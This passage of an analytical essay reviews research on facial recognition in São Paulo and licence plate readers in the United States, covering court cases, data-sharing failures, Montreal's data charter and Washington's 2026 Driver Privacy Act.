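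Neither report gives the number of faces scanned or of alerts that operators dismissed, so outsiders cannot work out how often the software itself is wrong. The data on race come from the warrants and are missing for 27 of the 36 mistaken matches in the second period. Where they exist, they describe the person the court wanted, not the person the guards mistakenly stopped. Reia and Cruz's claim about Black residents may well be right in São Paulo, but the city's figures can neither confirm nor refute it, and they contain no information on transgender people.

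Besides the capture of fugitives, the city credits Smart Sampa with helping police make 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act, and with finding 102 missing people in its first year. Officials told AFP that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025. ABCD Jornal's *Smart Sampa alcança a marca de 1.000 foragidos da Justiça* reports 89% approval in a poll by the research firm IPESPE. A camera recognised the thousandth fugitive, a man sentenced to 32 years for rape, as he entered a health clinic.

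These are real benefits, but not all of them depend on facial recognition. An operator can see a robbery on ordinary video without knowing who the robber is, so a ban on facial recognition might leave many of the 6,850 arrests unaffected. Robberies fell, but there is no comparison to separate the cameras' effect from that of other changes. Almost half of the fugitives fall under "other" offences. According to AFP, nearly all of these people owed child support, which led Amarilis Costa of the lawyers' network Liberdade to call the system a means of "civil control". Collecting child support is a worthwhile aim, but officials usually give other reasons for putting cameras in clinics.

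By late 2025, half of the 40,000 cameras belonged to private owners, including shops and homes, and the city had begun to put cameras on police motorcycles and buses. Bairros (2026) reports in *Smart Sampa Cidadão* that the city then launched a helicopter with facial recognition and an app that lets residents check licence plates.

The city says it stores no personal information except images linked to wanted or missing people. Yet when Morando uploaded a photograph of himself to show AFP how the system worked, pictures of him around the city appeared within seconds. Unless technicians had added him to a list beforehand, the system can trace people who are neither wanted nor missing. In November 2026 the police opened an inquiry into failures in Smart Sampa after restricted data had been exposed online for about 11 months, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para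 investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026).

### The campaign for a ban

In 2009, well before Smart Sampa, some groups that later joined the Brazilian campaign signed the Madrid Declaration, which called for a moratorium on facial recognition. Groups in Brazil now do much of this work through Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, and groups across Latin America do so through a similar network, Al Sur. The coalitions speak at public hearings, lobby legislators and regulators, and help one another with lawsuits. Reia and Cruz write that facial recognition pushed digital rights groups, which had been mostly white, to work with organisations that campaign against racism and police brutality.

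Campaigns against facial recognition include *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("Take my face out of your sights"), an open letter, and *Sai da Minha Cara* ("Get out of my face"), which produced bills. Reimont, a Rio city councillor, and Dani Monteiro, a state legislator, introduced the first two bills in 2021. In June 2022, more than 50 city and state legislators introduced bills to ban facial recognition in public spaces. They argued that the cameras restrict freedom of movement by treating everyone as a suspect.

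All of the June 2022 sponsors belonged to three left-wing parties, which suggests that the bills would struggle in most legislatures. Reia and Cruz do not mention any that passed, and they acknowledge that the campaign could not yet match the "avalanche" of new systems. Smart Sampa's 89% approval in a poll can't settle whether the city respects people's rights, but it makes it hard to describe the campaign as the response of São Paulo's residents. The campaign comes mainly from organised groups, some of which depend on foundations and technology companies for money. Reia and Cruz criticise this dependence because it can influence what the groups campaign about.

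Some cities have taken the milder approach of creating municipal data protection councils, where representatives of government, business, universities and civil society advise the city on following the LGPD. These councils probably have little influence over police cameras. Lobato and colleagues explain that the LGPD leaves public security to a separate law, which Congress had not passed when they wrote, although the LGPD's general principles still apply.

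### The metro cases and Buenos Aires

Reia and Cruz consider courts and government agencies the most successful way to challenge surveillance in Brazil so far. Their main examples are two lawsuits over the São Paulo metro. In the first, the state's Court of Justice ruled against ViaQuatro, the private operator of the yellow line, for capturing images of passengers as they looked at advertisements. In the second, the court stopped the state metro company from installing facial recognition on three other lines because the system could affect residents' fundamental rights.

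The ViaQuatro case concerned a company that filmed its customers for commercial purposes, so it is limited evidence of how a court would treat a search for fugitives. The other case is closer to Smart Sampa, but the court suspended the system because of what it might do, which is weaker than a final ruling that the system was illegal. The suspension may also have been lifted since 2022, when Reia and Cruz's account of both cases ends.

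Idec, the consumer institute where Cruz has an address, was a party to both lawsuits, alongside public defenders. It also made the complaints that led the federal consumer agency to fine the clothing chain Hering for using facial recognition without customers' knowledge. The 2023 article cites an earlier piece by Cruz for its claim that litigation has worked best. The rulings themselves are not in doubt, but an associate of Idec is not the best judge of how much Idec's victories achieved.

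Reia and Cruz's Latin American parallel is stronger because it rests on evidence of actual misuse. A court in Buenos Aires suspended the city's system for finding fugitives after discovering that the security ministry had illegally used the biometric data of 7.5 million people who were not wanted. The case also shows why a promise to search only for fugitives needs outside checks, since officials had access to far more data than the search required.

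### Techno-authoritarianism

According to its abstract, *Smart infrastructure, techno-authoritarianism, and the threat to democracy in Brazil* (Reia, 2025) draws on eight years of fieldwork and on policy and legal analysis to examine how Brazil's smart city agenda "enables" techno-authoritarianism. The term refers to the use of digital technology to extend state control and weaken democratic checks. Opaque policymaking lets foreign and local technology companies influence how cities are run, and cities install surveillance in the name of innovation, often without democratic debate. Reia connects this to a global trend of "technosolutionist urbanism", in which digital infrastructure serves to monitor, control and commodify residents, and calls for transparent and participatory rules based on human rights.

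Other writers attribute the threat mainly to the government in power, whereas Reia puts more weight on companies and on the way cities adopt technology. Data Privacy Brasil's *Defending Brazil from techno-authoritarianism* credits that organisation with coining the term "techno-authoritarianism" to describe the Bolsonaro government's attacks on digital rights. Peron, Magalhães and Caetano (2025), in *Beyond digital repression*, also connect it with radical right governments in Israel, Hungary and Brazil that use supposedly "smart" crime control against their opponents.

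The facial recognition cases favour Reia on this point, because cameras have spread under governments outside the radical right. Bahia had a governor from the left-wing Workers' Party when it installed Salvador's system, although legislators from the same party later sponsored bans. São Paulo's mayor, Ricardo Nunes, belongs to the centrist MDB. But the cases also weaken the case for calling these cities authoritarian. São Paulo has held a council hearing, published its errors and faced a police inquiry, so some democratic checks still work. The evidence better supports the claim that cities are building equipment an authoritarian government could use than the claim that they already govern in an authoritarian way. Part of the problem may also have a less sinister cause, the gap that Simao and Santos found between Brazil's smart city principles and its practice.

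The cameras may also be partly for show. A public counter outside the monitoring centre, the *Prisômetro* ("prisonometer"), displays a running total of Smart Sampa's arrests. A critic named Fernandes told Brasil de Fato that the counter achieved nothing except political marketing, while the city called it transparency. The counter displays arrests much more prominently than errors, which supports Fernandes, though the city publishes the errors elsewhere. If mayors buy cameras because voters like to see arrests, the pressure comes from voters as well as suppliers, and more public participation would not necessarily lead to fewer cameras.

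Pereira, Israel and colleagues (2025) bring these explanations together in *Building a Digital Wall*, a study of Curitiba's Digital Wall surveillance project. They find that the project combines the "fable" of the smart city with fears about violence, which attracts public money and makes surveillance seem legitimate. They also describe the public-private partnerships behind the project and its use as a showcase for a new kind of walled smart city. The study supports Reia's account of the smart label and private involvement, but it gives fear of crime a larger role than Reia's abstract does. It is not entirely independent evidence, because one of its authors, Rodrigo Firmino, was among the experts Reia and Cruz interviewed in 2019.

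## Montreal's data charter, a UN benchmark for cities, and US licence plate readers

Reia's work in Canada and for the United Nations deals with general rules for urban data. Their recent writing on the United States is about automatic licence plate readers, which spread across the country faster than rules on their use.

### Montreal's Digital Data Charter

Montreal published the first version of its Digital Data Charter in October 2020, while Reia was at McGill University. Ville de Montréal's *Charte des données numériques* (2020) groups 13 principles under three commitments: protecting human rights, putting the common good first, and using data for the city's future. Many of the principles are vague, but a resident could check whether the city follows some of them. The city promised to ban bodies under the city council from collecting biometric data without consent, including through facial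 recognition. It also promised to list the sensors in public places, explain what each was for, and favour open formats over those tied to one supplier. A system like Smart Sampa could not meet the consent condition because it scans everyone who walks past.

The charter also allowed experimental projects to depart from some of its principles for a limited time if they respected human rights, the city documented them, and a neutral body confirmed their benefit. This exception could have mattered a great deal, since facial recognition reached the streets of Rio through a pilot.

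In *A Starting Point* (2021), Reia and Ana Brandusescu, a colleague at McGill, responded to the public consultation on the charter. They called the charter "a good start" towards better data governance and digital rights in the city, and recommended changes to both the principles and the consultation process.

The city later revised the charter in response to comments. Ville de Montréal's *La Charte des données numériques* lists the main ones without naming who made them. One commenter objected that the clause on experiments created a loophole, and the city deleted the sentence that allowed the exceptions. Others wanted monitoring, and the city promised a first progress report by the end of 2024. It left commitments on Indigenous data sovereignty to a later version, saying that it had to define them with Indigenous communities. The city's account doesn't link any particular change to Reia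 and Brandusescu. The city's executive committee approved the new version in September 2024, together with Montreal's first AI strategy, according to Ville de Montréal (2024).

The charter remains weak in one respect, because the city designed it as non-binding guidance. It applies to municipal departments and boroughs, and the city only invites others to follow it, according to the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *Montréal's principles for protecting human rights in the digital age*. A resident who discovers an unlisted sensor can embarrass the city, but would need an ordinary law, such as Quebec's privacy statute, to force it to act.

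### What counts as engagement

Brandusescu and Reia held a symposium for researchers, activists and practitioners in February 2022 and collected essays from it in *Artificial Intelligence in the City* (2022). In their introduction, they argue that public participation often amounts to consultations, freedom of information requests or the "passive harvesting" of opinions. They also mention that local police forces had used free trials of facial recognition software, a problem that recurs in Reia's work on licence plate readers.

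The contributors have different ideas about what would be better. Abigail Adu-Daako and Renée Sieber write that researchers usually judge engagement by how much power people have and how early they get involved, but seldom explain how to improve it. Mich Spieler, of the Centre for Community Organizations, wants cities to involve independent community groups from the start and pay them for their work. In her own essay, Sieber argues that meaningful participation may require enough political power to ban police from using facial recognition. Paris Marx adds that even sincere consultations often leave the public unable to stop a project.

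Sieber and Marx set a much harder test than Montreal's consultation, which let residents improve a document but not veto any technology. A veto wouldn't always produce the result the essayists want, however, since most people in São Paulo appear to like Smart Sampa. *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (Sieber, Brandusescu and van Geuns, 2026) still finds a "critical gap in public participation" in how Canadian municipalities adopt AI, and finds that local AI governance relies on outsourced systems.

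### The UN benchmark

Reia also helped create the Dynamic Policy Maturity Benchmark Model, which assesses a city's policies and whether they keep up with its technology. It appeared in *Policy benchmarks for digital transformation of people-centred cities* (2024), published by United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), an initiative led by the UN's telecommunications agency. Slides by Tratz-Ryan (2024), who led the work, list the characteristics to assess, including legal standards of human rights, citizen participation, non-discrimination and access to transport.

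A city uses the model to assess itself. It receives a description of the benchmark, the list of characteristics and a set of definitions, and can submit its assessment as a case study. The city is supposed to continue the assessment as technology changes, using key performance indicators to track progress. UVA School of Data Science's *Data Science Faculty Helps Shape New Policy Benchmarks* gives the example of a city adding AI to its services. The assessors identify possible harms, which triggers a check on whether existing policies can reduce them, and the people at risk get a chance to influence any new policy.

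Cities don't have to use the model, which U4SSC describes as a framework and principles to "guide" policy. It gives human rights the place that Reia found they lacked in the UN's earlier work on the New Urban Agenda. But a city that scores itself has a reason to be generous, and the example is hypothetical. A policy change that a real city made because of the benchmark would be better evidence that it works.

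The authorship is also a little awkward for Reia, who criticises corporate influence at the UN. Bettina Tratz-Ryan works for Gartner, which advises clients on technology, and was still presenting the model in November 2025 in *Dynamic Policy Maturity Benchmark on Digitalization for People-Oriented Cities* (Tratz-Ryan, 2025). Her job there does not make the content wrong. Reia's participation suggests that they object less to companies taking part than to companies deciding the outcome.

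### How licence plate readers work

In March 2026, Reia wrote about licence plate readers for *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for general readers. Live Science also published the article, under the title *AI systems are enabling mass surveillance in the US*. It is a short argument based on public information, whereas the Brazilian work drew on interviews and observation.

A licence plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, and software turns the plate into text. The system stores the text and image with the time and place, usually in the cloud. It compares the plate with police lists, such as the National Crime Information Center's federal database, and alerts local officers instantly if it finds a match. It also keeps records of vehicles that do not match, which police can search later by plate or by details such as make and colour. Flock Safety, one of the biggest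 suppliers, runs a national network that lets officers search for vehicles far outside their own city.

To send alerts about stolen cars, the system needs a list of stolen cars and could delete every other plate almost immediately, but to support searches of where someone drove last week, it must keep records of everybody. A lawsuit over the 176 Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, shows how detailed these records can be. According to Schneier's *Flok License Plate Surveillance*, the cameras logged Lee Schmidt, a retired veteran, 526 times between mid-February and early July, or almost four times a day. They logged a second plaintiff, Crystal Arrington, 849 times, and neither plaintiff was wanted by the police.

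Reia argues that AI did much to turn the cameras into mass surveillance. But London's police were already tracking plates in the 1970s, and comparing a plate with a list does not require recent AI. Storing and sharing the data did much to bring about the change. AI adds more to searches, because it lets an officer who does not know the plate search by a description of the vehicle. Laperruque's *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* (2026) gives a better example of the danger Reia has in mind. US Customs and Border Protection uses AI to flag "suspicious" driving patterns, and officers have stopped and searched people as a result.

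### Contracts and free trials

Johnson City, Tennessee, signed a ten-year, US$8 million contract with Flock in 2025. Richmond, Virginia, paid the company over US$1 million between October 2024 and November 2025, then extended its contract despite opposition from some residents. Reia uses these figures to show that the cameras are expensive, but judging whether they are worth the money would also require knowing how many each city got and what else it could have bought.

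The free trials are a more serious problem. Reia writes that companies offer police free equipment and access to data "in ways that bypass local oversight laws". The article does not name a city where this happened, but if a council reviews surveillance only when it approves spending, a free camera gives it nothing to review. By the time the council sees a bill, officers may already depend on the system. Rio's police had the same opportunity when they tested facial recognition without public money.

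A council can close this gap by regulating use as well as purchases. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's campaign page *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*, more than 26 US cities have laws that require transparency before officials approve or expand surveillance technology. In Natick, Massachusetts, the elected board ordered the police to leave a Flock pilot programme in January 2026.

### When enforcement priorities change

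Reia mainly argues that a city cannot fix the purpose of its cameras when it buys them, because a change in enforcement priorities, or in what counts as a crime, is enough to give them a new one. Rio's operations centre changed in a similar way when a new mayor emphasised security. Johnson City's contract will run through the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032, so the council that signed it could not know what future federal officials would want from the data.

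The best example is a 2025 abortion investigation in Texas. According to *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (Goldstein-Street, 2026), the authorities searched thousands of cameras, some as far away as Washington state and Illinois, for a woman they believed had self-administered an abortion. Both states allow abortion. Cities there had bought the cameras to enforce their own laws, and Texas police used them in a case those laws would not have supported.

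Reia also points to immigration enforcement, and reports that Customs and Border Protection gained access to over 80,000 Flock cameras, which is close to the lower estimate of Flock's entire network. This is the number of cameras the agency could search, and it doesn't show how often the agency searched them. Reia's article doesn't mention that Flock had said by February 2026 that its pilot programmes with the agency and with Homeland Security Investigations were over.

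Federal agencies could still get data through local police after the pilots ended. Researchers, journalists and officials have found searches in which local officers gave "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason, apparently acting for federal agencies. According to the ACLU, Denver records show more than 1,400 searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since June 2024.

Reia's argument is strongest against long storage and national sharing of plate data, which, unlike patrol cars, let police trace a person's past movements and let a sheriff in another state search the records without asking. It is much weaker against a local system that checks for stolen cars and deletes everything else. A defender of the cameras could also reasonably reply to the broadest form of the argument that every police tool serves whatever laws are in force, and that nobody abolishes patrol cars because a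 legislature might pass a bad law.

### Who controls the sharing

Flock told NPR that every customer has "sole authority" to decide whether, when and with whom to share its data, and that the company had strengthened its controls and auditing. But in the same story, published by Michigan Public as *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026), NPR found that many city officials had not known how widely they were sharing data. Reia quotes Flock's statement and reports NPR's finding alongside it.

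Both can be true if a customer has the authority but does not understand the settings. Santa Cruz, California, was one of several cities that learned their data had gone into Flock's national network without officials' knowledge or intent, even though state law forbids sharing it with federal or out-of-state agencies. In Pflugerville, Texas, a records request showed that over 400 agencies had accessed the city's system, though only 83 were authorised. That is more than a misunderstanding about settings, and it is hard to reconcile with "sole authority".

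Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, denied having federal contracts before the company admitted to the border agency pilot in August 2025. Langley later acknowledged that some public statements had been inaccurate and that the system had lacked separate permissions for federal users. Flock then blocked certain search terms where state law forbids the searches, and made officers choose an offence from a menu. Susie O'Hara, a Santa Cruz council member, pointed out that an officer could choose a more "palatable" offence. Kabbas Azhar of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) likewise says in EPIC's *As License Plate Readers Expand in Texas, Privacy Advocates are Fighting Back* (2026) that Flock essentially runs on the honour system even where rules exist.

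### Do the cameras reduce crime?

Reia writes that few peer-reviewed studies have examined how effective licence plate readers are. In Reia's summary, these studies find little evidence that the cameras reduce violent crime, though the cameras seem to help solve some crimes, such as car thefts. So few studies are a weak basis for concluding that the cameras have no effect.

By August 2026 the debate had intensified, without much better evidence. Writers in *The Atlantic* and *The Free Press* had praised Flock as a vital tool against crime. Laperruque, who works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argues that there is "no real evidence" of major falls in crime. He cites an analysis by Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute, which found that crime fell after the pandemic in places with and without the cameras. Laperruque is an advocate, but this comparison is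 useful because a fall in crime after a city installs cameras is weak evidence that they work if crime also fell elsewhere.

The police can make a stronger case for licence plate readers by pointing to investigations, since a tool that helps solve crimes can be worth having even if it does not deter them. According to Michigan Public, the readers helped police find the body of the suspect in the Brown University shooting in December 2025. But a few famous cases cannot show how often the readers help or whether detectives would have succeeded without them.

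Any assessment of licence plate readers should also account for errors. The ACLU describes a case in which police held a mother and her children at gunpoint after cameras wrongly flagged their car as stolen. In Colorado, an officer accused a woman of theft based on a Flock match and refused to look at evidence that she was innocent. The second case was partly a failure of policing, which more accurate cameras would not necessarily fix.

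### Washington's Driver Privacy Act

The United States has no federal law that meaningfully limits the collection, storage or sale of location data, so Reia looks to the states. Their article describes Washington's Driver Privacy Act as a bill under discussion. The bill passed the House by 84 to 10 and the Senate by 39 to 10, and Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 30 March 2026. At least 23 other states had regulated licence plate readers since 2007, according to Government Technology (2026).

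Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) lets police use the readers for stolen vehicles, missing or endangered people, and felonies or gross misdemeanours. Several of its provisions deal directly with problems in Reia's article:

| Problem | Provision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Free trials | The rules cover any use, paid or free, and agencies must register their systems | No requirement for a council vote |
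| Free access to companies' data | Agencies need a warrant for privately held records | Applies only to state and local agencies |
| Federal and out-of-state searches | Suppliers must switch off unauthorised sharing by default | Courts can still order disclosure |
| New enforcement priorities | No use for immigration enforcement, protected health care or monitoring protected speech | A later legislature can change the law |
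| Tracking visits to clinics | No collection at the building or its immediate surroundings | Cameras on roads farther away can still record the trip |

To guard against false alerts, the act also requires officers to check the plate by eye and confirm it against the database, or find another reason for suspicion, before they stop a vehicle. The act has much more force than Montreal's charter because intentional misuse is a crime and people harmed by it can sue.

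The main dispute was over how long police could keep the records. The original bill set a limit of 72 hours, and the final act allows 21 days. The ACLU's Washington chapter, which had led the campaign for regulation, called the longer period unacceptable. Senator Yasmin Trudeau, the sponsor, called the act the strongest in the country but also "the floor, not the ceiling". The alerts would work equally well with either limit, but three weeks of records can help detectives when a victim reports a crime late. Those records also cover many ordinary trips to a doctor or a lover.

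In August 2026, Flock cut its standard storage period to one week after a report that dozens of officers had used its system to stalk partners and acquaintances. The new limit is stricter than the act requires. But privacy experts noted exceptions to it, and a company can reverse a policy more easily than a state can repeal a law.

The act may eventually produce better evidence on crime, too. By December 2027, each agency must submit an annual report on its total plate readings, the stops or arrests that resulted from matches, and the stolen vehicles it recovered. São Paulo's reports on Smart Sampa do not include the comparable total, the number of faces scanned.

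### DeFlock and the cancelled contracts

Reia ends the article with DeFlock, an online project that maps licence plate readers so that communities can resist them. Will Freeman, a Colorado activist, runs it, and volunteers supply the locations. It had mapped more than 76,000 readers by February 2026. In *The Quiet Expansion of Mass Surveillance, and Why Indiana Should Push Back*, Conrad and Drake (2026) estimate that there are 80,000 to 100,000 Flock cameras alone, so the map was probably missing many. They also cite Flock's figure of over 20 billion scans a month, or roughly 7,000 to 8,000 a day per camera.

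Langley called DeFlock "terroristic" and told customers that activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness" were attacking the company and the police. Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, replied that residents asking questions about the technology were "democracy in action". Staunton ended its contract a few days later.

NPR counted at least 30 localities that had switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026. By late August, Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 that month, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Tallahassee, Florida, suspended its contracts with both Flock and Motorola in September.

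The total is small beside Flock's more than 5,000 police customers, and the company said in February that it was gaining many more agencies than it was losing. Leaving Flock doesn't always mean giving up the technology. Cleveland extended its contract for six months and plans to seek bids for a new supplier in 2027. But the cancellations show that residents can stop a system already in use, the kind of power Sieber and Marx wanted them to have. In Flagstaff, Arizona, the police had tried to save their 36 cameras by cutting data storage from 30 days to 14 and sharing data with only two local agencies. The council ended the contract anyway, because residents no longer trusted the company.

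Some cities then had trouble getting the cameras removed. According to Techdirt, Flock reinstalled cameras in Evanston, Illinois, after the city ordered them removed, and the city had to send a cease-and-desist order. Hughes (2026) reported in November, in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service*, that police departments were unplugging or removing cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests. Work crews in one county took down 120 defunct cameras, according to TechRadar's *Work crews remove 120 defunct Flock cameras in US county*. Washington's act makes public agencies the owners of the data their systems collect but does not say who must take down the cameras when a contract ends.
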